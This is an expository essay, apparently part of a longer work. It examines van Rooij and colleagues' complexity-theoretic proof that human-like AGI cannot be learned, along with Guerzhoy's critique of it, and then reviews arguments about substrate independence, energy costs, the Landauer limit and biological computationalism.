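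The paper grants for the sake of argument that the mind is a computation, and so accepts that a suitable program exists. It claims that machine learning could never find one with resources that people could supply. To illustrate that something possible in principle may not be possible in practice, it quotes Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

### An engineer with ideal conditions

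The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia has several advantages over real engineers:

- The examples are a fair sample of human behaviour, and Dr Ingenia can keep drawing more.
- They contain no errors and no irrelevant details.
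- Any learning method is available for free, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- At least one program that would do the job is sure to exist.

If the task is infeasible even under these conditions, the reasoning goes, it must be infeasible for real engineers with messy internet data.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. Dr Ingenia receives a limit K on the length of the program and a way of sampling from a distribution D, which represents how people behave. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

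Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation drawn from D, written as a string of n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat random choice.

The learning method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

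This is an extremely low standard. Suppose a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, and 32 of the 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like. Choosing at random produces a human-like behaviour 3.125% of the time. With ε = 1/n² and δ = 1/n, Dr Ingenia needs a program that does so 3.1251% of the time, and needs to find such a program in only one attempt out of a thousand. According to the theorem, no tractable method can do even this.

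### Reductions and NP-hardness

The proof uses reduction, the standard way to show that a problem is hard. A reduction translates every case of one problem into a case of another, so that the answer to the second gives the answer to the first.

For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match reduces to SAT, the problem of deciding whether each statement in a list can be made true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. Each condition joins some of the statements, or their negations, with "or". The translation uses three statements for each country, such as "Belgium is red". One condition per country requires it to have a colour. For every border and every colour, another condition forbids the two neighbours from both having that colour. A map with 50 countries and 100 borders becomes 150 statements and 350 conditions, which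 a computer can write down almost instantly.

Anyone with a fast method for SAT could therefore also colour maps quickly, so if map-colouring is hard, SAT is hard too. The translation has to start from the hard problem, because translating an easy problem into a new one doesn't show whether the new one is hard.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If P ≠ NP, no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Some cases, or even most that arise in practice, may still be easy.

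### Perfect or no better than chance

Van Rooij and colleagues start their reduction from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of a source of examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, a limit k on program length, and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program no longer than k predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of that length, however slow, predicts labels with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

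The problem is to find out which case is true. For n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the permitted edge over guessing in the second case is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Although the two cases are so far apart, Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling them apart is NP-hard. This settled a question that the computer scientist Ker-I Ko had raised in 1991. Hirahara's reduction uses random numbers, so the problem is intractable if computers cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time, even when they may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. This assumption is slightly different from P ≠ NP. Most specialists believe it too, but nobody has proved it.

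The source of the difficulty in Hirahara's cases is unexpected. The labels follow a very simple rule, which adds up certain bits of the string and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the strings have three bits and the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 0 and 111 → 0. The first and third examples differ only in the last bit, so the last bit must count. The second example then shows that the middle bit counts too, and the first example shows that the first bit doesn't. A computer can quickly work out which bits count, even for strings of thousands of bits, using Gaussian elimination.

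As Hirahara points out, finding a rule that fits is therefore easy, but it is hard to decide whether a program within the length limit can express such a rule. An engineer allowed a longer program could write the rule out in full and predict the labels well.

This makes Hirahara's theorem a less natural model of AI research than it first appears, because engineers can usually buy more memory. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that a larger memory only replaces K with a larger K. But the cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard at the old limit may be easy at the new one. There is other evidence that some functions are hard to learn with programs of any feasible length. For example, secure encryption would be impossible if a learner could work out every hidden rule from examples. So the existence of unlearnable functions does not depend on the length limit, although this proof does.

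### The reduction to AI-by-Learning

Suppose that some tractable method M solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings of bits as "situations" and the labels 0 and 1 as "behaviours", and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on examples from the source. It produces a program A.
3. Test A on new examples and count how often it gives the right label.
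4. Repeat the process many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If this program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M has some chance of beating random guessing on each run. If that chance is 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If no perfect program exists, nothing within the length limit can do noticeably better than chance, so M can't either. Each test needs enough examples to distinguish success from luck. Over a million new examples, luck typically moves a score of 50% by only about 0.05 percentage points, so a program that is right 51% of the time is easy to detect.

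Every step takes polynomial time. M would therefore give a tractable method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and through it for every problem in NP. If no such method exists, M doesn't exist and AI-by-Learning is intractable.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to scale machine learning up to situations of human complexity will consume "an *astronomical* amount of resources". They expect no human-like AI within the next few decades. Van Rooij went further in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, where she said it is impossible to create AGI with human-level cognition.

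They also draw conclusions about existing systems. Companies built these systems in a feasible amount of time, so on this reasoning the systems cannot have solved the intractable problem and must be "decoys", which look human in casual use but fail under rigorous testing. The group thinks the same applies to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. If engineers could build these one at a time and then combine them, they would have a tractable way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

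The group is mainly concerned with cognitive science. They object to "makeism", their word for the belief that building a mind is possible and is a good way, or even the only way, to understand it. They want researchers to use computational ideas to work out what minds could and could not be like, without treating a trained model as a theory of the mind or as a substitute for people in experiments.

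Some of what they infer about existing systems would not follow even from a sound theorem. They write that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But 100 bits can describe about 10³⁰ situations, so a program that was right in 99.9% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁷. They also tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". This makes the prediction hard to refute, because they can attribute any success to weak testing.

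Their claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's standard is easier to check, and very hard to believe. Writing is a human behaviour, and language models continue a sentence with a suitable word far more often than a random choice from the dictionary would. A defender could correctly reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex, and that success at one level of complexity shows nothing about higher ones. But then the theorem shows nothing about how well a model copes with the situations people face, which have limited complexity.

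### Any distribution or the human one

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that the proof has a more basic problem, because it uses the letter D for two different things. *Computational Brain & Behavior* published his paper, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, in 2026.

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, however, M has to learn from whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and those distributions are unrelated to human behaviour. The appendix to the 2024 paper says that M must succeed "regardless of the distribution". A method might therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail completely on Hirahara's examples.

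With this requirement, the proof can work, but AI-by-Learning then means learning any function that has a short enough program, from any source that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The conclusion is that no tractable method learns all such functions, and researchers have accepted a result of this kind since Valiant's work in 1984. Without the requirement, AI-by-Learning is about people, but the reduction fails.

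Human behaviour is highly structured. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where a model of how people play has to reflect the rules, and this excludes most of the distributions a computer could sample. He makes the same point about natural images, which have a characteristic hierarchical structure.

He tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The situations become photographs, the behaviours become labels, and "human-like" becomes "correctly labelled". No step of the proof uses any fact about people, so it still works and now shows that no tractable method can learn to label these photographs even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network whose first five guesses included the right label about 85% of the time. Five random guesses among the thousand possible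 labels would include it 0.5% of the time.

Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly tractable, in case someone objects that the three were lucky with an intractable problem. The task is to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner that considers only the 256 whole-number cut-offs needs about 850 examples to get within 1% of perfect accuracy with 95% confidence, by the formula for choosing among a finite set of rules. The proof would make this task intractable too, so something must be wrong with the proof or with how it represents the claim.

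### Hard problems with easy cases

The underlying mistake is to infer that one case is hard because the general problem is hard. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, meaning that no fast method succeeds on all cases. It doesn't establish how hard any particular case is.

Guerzhoy illustrates this with SAT. With 100 statements there are about 10³⁰ ways of choosing true or false, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method deals with every possible set of conditions. But if every condition joins only two statements, the problem, called 2-SAT, becomes easy. Take these three conditions:

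- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or C

If C is false, the second condition makes A false and the third makes B false, which breaks the first condition. So C must be true. When one part of a two-part condition is false, the other must be true, so a computer can follow the consequences instead of trying every combination. Anyone who claims that a particular SAT problem is intractable therefore first has to check that it isn't one with only two-part conditions.

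Van Rooij and colleagues have not made that check for human behaviour. They describe their result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and a low standard, which make the task easier. But they also require success on every distribution, which makes it harder, possibly by a great deal, so the result is not a lower limit on the difficulty of anything real engineers do.

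Worst-case theory probably cannot express the claim the proof needs, which is that learning from the human distribution in particular is intractable. The proof assumes that a program of some fixed length generates human behaviour. A "learning method" could ignore its data and simply print that program. If K is large enough to hold the program and the program runs fast enough, this method solves AI-by-Learning for the human distribution immediately, however complex the situations. The method is useless because nobody knows what it should print, but it exists if the proof's assumptions are true, so the human distribution alone cannot be intractable in the formal sense. Engineers want to know whether they can find a good method with the knowledge and computers they have, and a theorem about all distributions doesn't answer that.

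The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, dismissing complexity theory as a source of practical limits on AI because its results mostly concern exact and fully general solutions to ever larger problems. This objection doesn't fully apply to the Ingenia theorem, which covers learners that use randomness and do only slightly better than guessing. But the theorem is still about fully general learners, and AGI doesn't have to be one.

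AGI also doesn't have to imitate people. AI-by-Learning counts a behaviour as correct only if a person might have shown it, so a chess program fails whenever it finds a move no human would consider. Machines can reach human-level performance by practising against a clear measure of success, as programs did in chess and Go, and the theorem doesn't cover this kind of learning.

### Barriers to a repaired proof

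Guerzhoy describes three obstacles that a better proof of intractability would have to overcome. He does not claim that AGI is learnable, or that proving it unlearnable is impossible.

A mathematician would first need an exact definition of human-like behaviour, because a reduction has to turn cases of a hard problem into examples of that behaviour. Arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to be "almost" arbitrary does not remove this need. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict their distributions to those that a computer can sample quickly, but this excludes far too little. It allows distributions in which people mostly utter ungrammatical strings of symbols, and others in which each response is a cryptographic scrambling of the situation.

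A more promising approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, including ones that are practically impossible to work out from their results, so perhaps a learner would have to master them all. Guerzhoy has several doubts about this. People have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper. Learning may be much easier if the training data include the written steps, and removing those steps may make the task impossible for an uninteresting reason.

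His example is the one-time pad, a method of encryption that adds a secret random number to each letter of a message. No machine or person who sees the message and the result but not the secret numbers could learn to predict how the next letter will be encrypted, because every outcome is equally likely. A useful proof would need a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important in its own right. It is also unclear whether people execute arbitrary algorithms. They may use only procedures close to ones already written as computer code, and a learner with access to that code would have much less to discover.

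The remaining obstacle is inductive bias. The no free lunch theorems allow a learner to do badly on most functions but well on the ones that matter. Convolutional networks, which Krizhevsky's team used on ImageNet, learn quickly from photographs because they apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Researchers may never find a bias that suits general intelligence as well as this one suits images. To prove that they can't, a sceptic would need evidence about the world and human behaviour, which the current proof doesn't use.

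### If making minds were intractable for nature too

The broadest version of the claim is hard to reconcile with the existence of people. According to the dilemma in Guerzhoy's 2026 classification, if no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely. He prefers to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of computer scientists already do.

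A rough calculation shows how unlikely such an event could be. On Cotra's estimate, all the nervous systems in the history of life performed about 10⁴¹ operations. A blind search that tested one program per operation would have tried about as many programs as there are 136-bit strings. If the right program were only 1,000 bits long, the equivalent of 125 characters of ordinary computer text, the chance of finding it would be about one in 10²⁶⁰. Evolution evidently didn't search blindly, since natural selection kept partial improvements. It could do so because slightly better brains often made animals slightly more likely to survive.

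Guerzhoy's argument counts mainly against the general statement in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that creating human-level cognition is inherently intractable. It does not refute the Ingenia theorem, which concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such examples to copy.

Children are a closer comparison. A child sees a limited and messy sample of what people do and learns to behave as they do within a few years. If the theorem applied to every way of learning from the human distribution, it would apply to children too. One could reply that evolution gave children a suitable inductive bias, but that would mean such a bias can make the task feasible, and the theorem does not settle whether engineers can find one.

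### The theorem restated in 2026

Van Rooij repeated the claim in June 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. The article presents the intractability of AGI as an established result and warns that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The theorem gives no basis for such a date, because it describes how the required resources grow across all possible distributions and does not estimate how many operations or examples human-level ability would need.

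The article does not discuss the objection that human behaviour is one distribution among many. As of December 2026, van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy.

Their advice to psychologists depends less on the theorem. In Radboud University's account of the article, they point out that people made accurate tide tables long before anyone understood what causes the tides. Likewise, a model that predicts what people will do may explain nothing about how they think. That is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, even if it could do everything a person can. But a system could be AGI without explaining how people think, just as a ship's captain can rely on a tide table without knowing about the moon's gravity.

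## What each theory requires of the physical substrate

Van Rooij and her colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a program could reproduce human cognition. Other sceptics doubt that a program is enough. They argue that thinking depends on its substrate, the physical material and organisation that carry it out, so silicon chips may never do what neurons do. Their opponents defend substrate independence, the claim that a capacity depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

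### Octopuses, corkscrews and Morse code

In 1967 Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain were one particular physical state of a human brain, an octopus could feel pain only if its very different nervous system could be in that same state. Putnam found it more plausible that pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes the animal pull away and avoid the danger later. Anything with a state that plays this role would be in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and it became a leading argument for functionalism.

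The octopus is weak evidence about computers because its brain is also made of neurons. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that a function has multiple realisations only if two systems do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways, and that octopus and human vision may not meet this condition. A pocket calculator is a better example, since it adds without neurons.

Some functions restrict the material more than others. Corkscrews can take many forms, but each needs a part rigid enough to pull a cork. Morse code requires only a difference between dots and dashes, so an operator can send it with light, sound or marks on paper. Philosophers call such a process medium-independent, and Gualtiero Piccinini argues that the brain's computations are medium-independent too. Someone can doubt this without giving up functionalism, as Godfrey-Smith does in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*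 (2016), because the functions that matter may be so detailed that few materials can carry them out.

Three claims about machines made of other materials are easy to confuse:

- Such a machine could behave as capably as a person.
- It could do so at a usable speed, with an amount of energy that people could supply.
- It would have the same experiences as a person.

Only the claims about behaviour and required resources concern AGI. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* likewise separates the question of whether AI can be intelligent from the question of whether it can be conscious.

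Many objections to machine minds concern only experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical make-up. Only three concern inputs and outputs. According to these, consciousness needs an uncomputable ability, needs interactions with the surroundings that no computer can approximate, or is too complex to compute in practice. On this classification, a digital machine might still do everything a person can even if the other eleven objections are all correct.

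### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment that David Chalmers discussed in his 2010 essay supports substrate independence more directly:

1. Replace one neuron with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before.
3. Repeat this until devices have replaced all the neurons.
4. The person's behaviour has not changed at any stage, so a brain made of devices can do whatever the original did.

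Chalmers used the story to defend uploading a conscious mind to a computer. He pointed out that a person who said she was conscious before the operation would still say so afterwards. It is harder to say whether she would be right, but the argument about behaviour doesn't depend on that.

The replacement argument depends on its first step, replacing a single neuron, which is harder than it sounds. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, stresses that neurons exchange more than electrical pulses. A pulse usually ends with the release of chemicals, and every neuron has a set of sensors for the molecules around it. A device that only passed on pulses would change its neighbours' behaviour, so a true replacement would also have to detect and release the right molecules. Assuming that engineers could build one is the simulation argument applied to one cell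 instead of a whole brain.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that chips are too big to fit among neurons, work at different speeds and need a different source of energy. He compares them to artificial hearts. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in 1982, but decades later such hearts were still only temporary replacements, because of problems with immune rejection, durability and power supply.

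These are serious obstacles to repairing a living person's brain, but AGI doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Heart–lung machines have done the work of organs from outside the body during surgery since the 1950s, and Chalmers also allowed the replacement parts to run on an external computer connected to the brain. Differences in speed matter even less, because electronic parts switch far faster than neurons and can be delayed to match them. Thagard's objection is stronger when it concerns the energy all these devices would use.

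### Thagard's argument from energy

Thagard set out this broader objection in 2022. In outline:

1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material substrate.
3. So information processing depends on the material substrate.
4. So substrate independence is false.

He uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He concedes that the argument is not strictly deductive, because this kind of dependence may not carry over from one step to the next. He concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases, not in every possible one.

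Thagard first points out that Turing's theory ignores energy, so a proof that two machines can compute the same functions doesn't show that they need similar amounts of it. Brains make up about 2% of a person's weight but use about 20% of the body's energy, and Thagard argues that humans could support such large brains only after cooking made food easier to digest. Even so, a brain needs only about 20 watts. Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart estimated in 2020 that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers, about as much as a nuclear power station produces.

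Thagard's argument shows that materials differ in how much energy they use, but not that they differ in what they can do. A petrol car and an electric car use energy very differently and can still reach the same town. Thagard answers that speed is part of many abilities, since an animal that recognises a predator too slowly will not survive. He is right, and a machine that took a year to answer a simple question would not be an AGI. But whether silicon is too slow or uses too much energy depends on how much computation the tasks need, and his premises don't establish that amount. He also accepts that AI might succeed through engineering that ignores how human minds work.

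### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed for one kind of computing step, erasing information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that this step always releases heat. An AND gate, for example, can erase information. If its output is 0, its inputs may have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which. If the machine keeps no other record of the inputs, losing that distinction must increase the disorder of the surroundings. A NOT gate erases nothing, because its input can always be worked out from its output.

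Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, gives the limit in a general form:

E ≥ k T × (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and pᵢ is the probability that the memory was in state i before the erasure. For a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the sum comes to ln 2, or 0.693. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

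If the bit was 90% likely to be 0, erasing it destroys less information, and the minimum falls to about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A brain that used all of its 20 watts for erasing bits could therefore erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

Even at 10¹⁵ synaptic signals a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, the limit would allow seven million erasures per signal.

If a machine performed the 10¹⁵ operations a second of Carlsmith's central estimate and erased 100 bits in each, the minimum power under Landauer's limit would be about 0.3 milliwatts at body temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts to perform that many operations, over two million times as much. Today's chips are therefore inefficient because of their engineering, and Landauer's limit doesn't prevent a digital machine from using as little energy as a brain.

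The formula contains the temperature but no property of neurons or silicon, so at a given temperature the limit is the same for both. It doesn't show how many erasures thinking requires, or how close any particular material can get to the minimum. The limit also doesn't apply to steps that can be undone, like the NOT gate's, although reversible computers are hard to build and generally have to run slowly to save energy.

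Carlsmith used the same limit to estimate the most computation that could be needed, reasoning that a brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so a computer shouldn't need many more operations a second than that. This estimate is sensible but not a proof, because a computer might need several operations to reproduce the effect of one erasure, and the brain may also use reversible processes.

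### Why evolution may have tied thought to cells

Chirimuuta gives the most developed argument that digital machines would need too much energy. She calls a system practically medium-independent if a formal description of it can feasibly be run in a fundamentally different material and accounts for all the abilities that people have observed in the system. Microsoft Word meets this standard because engineers could probably build a suitable computer from components other than silicon, although a version of Babbage's mechanical engine would be far too slow.

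She argues that brains fail the test. Artificial neural networks run easily on chips, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its abilities. A simulation of every relevant molecule might reproduce them all, but it would take too much computing power to run.

To explain why evolution would have produced such a system, Chirimuuta imagines using a person's forearm to send signals. A digital code with two positions, up and down, conveys one bit, while an analogue code conveys much more because it can use every angle the observer can distinguish. But the analogue code depends on how arms move, so it would be difficult to transfer to a candle or a shoe. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so natural selection favoured brains that used as many of their cells' physical properties as possible. If nearly every property contributes to the brain's function, no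 simple description will capture what the brain does.

The arm also shows that the advantage can be limited. Distinguishing 1,000 angles conveys only about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten arms with two positions each could send the same message more reliably, since it is easy to mistake one angle for the next. Analogue signalling can save a lot of energy when rough precision is enough, but the saving has to be measured case by case.

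Engineers can also use more energy than evolution could, because a data centre can draw on a power station, while an animal must find its own food. A brain may use its chemistry to do with little energy what a chip can do with a larger but still feasible amount. Chirimuuta herself says that someone should estimate whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or a cosmic shortage of resources. A rough estimate combines the levels of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap with the H100's energy use, about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The last column assumes electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

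| What the machine computes | Operations a second | Power | Electricity bill for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever is enough to match a brain's abilities, on Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 700 watts | $600 |
| The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 700 kilowatts | $600,000 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 7 gigawatts | $6 billion |
| Concentrations of signalling and other small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 7 terawatts, about twice the world's electricity supply | $6 trillion |
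| Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | About 18,000 times the power of the Sun | None could pay it |

The real figures would be higher, because these leave out cooling and communication between chips and assume that the chips always run at full speed. The table supports Chirimuuta if intelligence depends on the brain's detailed chemistry, but counts against her if the firing of neurons, or a quite different method, is enough. She acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail is necessary, and cites a very simplified model of part of the cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

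The computing cost of a fixed AI workload is also falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Most of the improvement comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations and therefore less energy. Nobody knows whether simulations of brain chemistry would improve as fast.

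Chirimuuta concludes that "human-like AGI running on digital hardware is not feasible". But she defines human-like AGI as a system that approximates the brain's own algorithms and has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding. She allows that neural networks may have an "alien" kind of intelligence. Such a machine would be an AGI if it performed as well as a typical person.

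### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru made a related case in 2025, in a paper on biological and artificial consciousness. They accept that brains compute but deny that brains do so as digital computers do. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) carries their own account of three differences:

- Brains combine separate events, such as the firing of a neuron, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and each affects the other.
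- Processes at every scale, from single molecules to the whole brain, are so closely linked that no clean line separates software from hardware.
- The need to save energy shapes what a brain can represent and how it learns.

In Malinkovic and Aru's view, changing a brain's physical parts changes its computation, whereas an engineer can replace a computer's chip with one of a different design and run the same program. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* quotes their summary, "the substrate is the algorithm".

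One reply is that a digital computer can approximate continuous changes as closely as anyone needs. Suppose a neuron's voltage leaks away so that 36.79% of it remains after 20 milliseconds. A program that updates the voltage every tenth of a millisecond subtracts 0.5% of the current value each time. After 200 updates, 0.995²⁰⁰, or 36.70%, remains. Updating ten times as often gives 36.78%. Random fluctuations in a real neuron are usually larger than either error.

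The close links between scales are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy a brain. They would mean that brains lack the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes, so a faithful simulation might need the amounts of power at the bottom of the table. But the links don't restrict machines that perform the same tasks in another way.

Milinkovic and Aru write that digital systems can become more capable, and that capability is "only part of the story". Their paper's abstract, reproduced in New Savanna's *Biological computationalism (why computers won't be conscious)* (2025), concludes that current AI is unlikely to replicate conscious processing as it arises in biology. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that they would accept a material other than living cells if it had the same style of organisation.

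*Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the difference alone doesn't show that consciousness requires biology. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) regards it as an empirical question whether living material has features that no other material can replicate.

### Intelligence as work per unit of information

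Fagan's theory, from January 2026, treats intelligence as a kind of physical efficiency:

χ = W / I

W is the useful work that an agent brings about in its surroundings, and I is the information it irreversibly processes in doing so, measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). If two robots each do 1,000 joules of useful work, the one that irreversibly processes ten times as much information is a tenth as intelligent on this measure.

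Fagan calls the theory substrate-neutral, meaning that it doesn't restrict intelligence to any one material. An agent may store information in the chemistry of living tissue, the electric charge of a chip or the rotation of a particle. The material does limit how efficiently a system can be intelligent, because it determines which physical quantity the agent must give off when it erases information, and therefore the minimum amount. If that quantity is heat, the minimum is Landauer's limit.

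Efficiency in this sense, however, has little to do with general ability. A float switch that opens a sluice gate when a reservoir is full could let a million kilograms of water fall ten metres, releasing about 10⁸ joules. If the switch's decision counts as one erased bit, its efficiency is about 1.4 × 10⁸ joules per nat. A mathematician who spends an hour on a proof has a far lower efficiency, because she processes vastly more information and moves only a pen.

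Fagan also defines a version that counts only work towards a chosen goal. This doesn't help if the goal is to lower the reservoir. He says the definition does not directly measure success at tasks, so it can't be used to decide whether a machine is an AGI. A wasteful machine might do everything a person can, and a very efficient one might do only one thing. The theory is more useful for comparing the energy use of systems that already do the same job.

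### Software and the machine that interprets it

A program does nothing until hardware runs it, and what it does depends on the hardware. The eight bits 01000001, for example, stand for the letter A in one program and the number 65 in another. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that this dependence on hardware undermines claims about how intelligent a piece of software could be.

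Bennett describes an agent's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the machine that interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which the results count. AIXI is the ideal choice of f₁ only if everyone agrees on f₂. AIXI behaves stupidly when defined with the bad reference machines that Leike and Hutter constructed. He calls the idea of a software mind in a hardware body "computational dualism", comparing it to René Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind controls the body through a gland in the brain.

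Bennett's alternative describes the agent, its body and its surroundings as parts of one system. It also replaces AIXI's preference for short programs, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Among the rules that fit the examples so far, Bennett's learner chooses the "weakest", the one compatible with the most possible situations. He proves that no other preference would let it learn from fewer examples on average, and takes this as an upper bound on intelligence. He infers that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists of software superintelligence expect.

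Bennett is right that nobody can rate a program without specifying what runs it, but engineers do specify this. Anyone can check how a particular program performs on a particular computer, and the same program can usually run on new hardware with an interpreter. The problem of bad reference machines applies to ideal agents, and AGI doesn't have to be ideal.

His own bound also depends on choices. It holds only for a fixed "abstraction layer", the limited set of distinctions that a given body or computer can make, and it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this assumption by arguing that the environment doesn't favour any goal. That may be true of the universe, but people spend far more time talking and planning than on arbitrary tasks, and a learner biased towards what people do could outperform his on those tasks. The critique therefore corrects how people talk about intelligence,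 but it doesn't rule out any machine.

### Consciousness and living organisation

Some theories of consciousness put strict conditions on hardware. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, holds that a system's consciousness depends on how its physical parts affect one another, whatever program it runs. Under this theory, two computers could give identical answers even if only one was conscious. The theory therefore does not limit how capable a machine without consciousness could be.

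The biological argument about agency requires living organisation, but that organisation may not have to be carbon-based. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) discusses clouds of charged dust in an electrically charged gas. The grains can form spiral strands that channel the flow of particles around them, and the flow holds the strands together. If the flow stops, the strands immediately fall apart, whereas someone can pause a computer simulation and resume it later.

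Hinrichs and colleagues think that life and consciousness need this dependence on a constant flow of energy, though they don't claim that the dust is alive. For AGI, the dependence matters only if it improves what a machine can do, and a chess program paused overnight will still choose the same move in the morning.

### The demands compared

If a theory were correct, a machine would have to meet the requirements listed for it below. "Argued" means the theory's supporters give reasons that fall short of proof.

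| Theory | What it demands | Proved, argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation argument | Any universal computer, with enough time and memory | Proved that such a computer can run any program; assumed that it can simulate a brain |
| Lucas's argument | Something other than a machine that follows fixed rules | Argued |
| Penrose's argument | Non-computable physics | Argued |
| Physical symbol systems | Any universal computer with enough memory | Argued from examples |
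| Searle's Chinese Room | For understanding, the causal powers of a brain; for behaviour, nothing special | Argued |
| Neural networks | Any universal computer with enough memory | Proved that suitable networks can run any program; assumed that training can find a capable one |
| AIXI | More than any computer can do | Proved |
| AIXItl | Any universal computer, but with far more time than anyone has | Proved |
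| Brain emulation | Enough speed and energy | Assumed that some affordable level of detail is enough |
| Estimates from lifetimes and evolution | Enough speed and energy | Assumed that AGI is feasible in principle; the amounts are estimates |
| Landgrebe and Smith's argument | A model of a living, complex system that nobody can obtain | Argued |
| Biological agency | Living organisation | Argued |
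| Intractability of learning | More computation than anyone could supply, on any hardware | Proved for learning from arbitrary sources, if a standard conjecture holds; assumed for human behaviour |
| Thagard's argument | Enough speed and energy, which depend on the material | Argued |
| Practical medium dependence | For human-like AGI, materials much like living cells | Argued |
| Biological computationalism | For consciousness, organisation like that of a living brain | Argued |
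| Fagan's physical theory | Enough energy to pay for each erasure, in any material | Minimum cost derived from physics; definition of intelligence assumed |
| Bennett's critique | A specified machine as well as a program, but no particular material | Argued |
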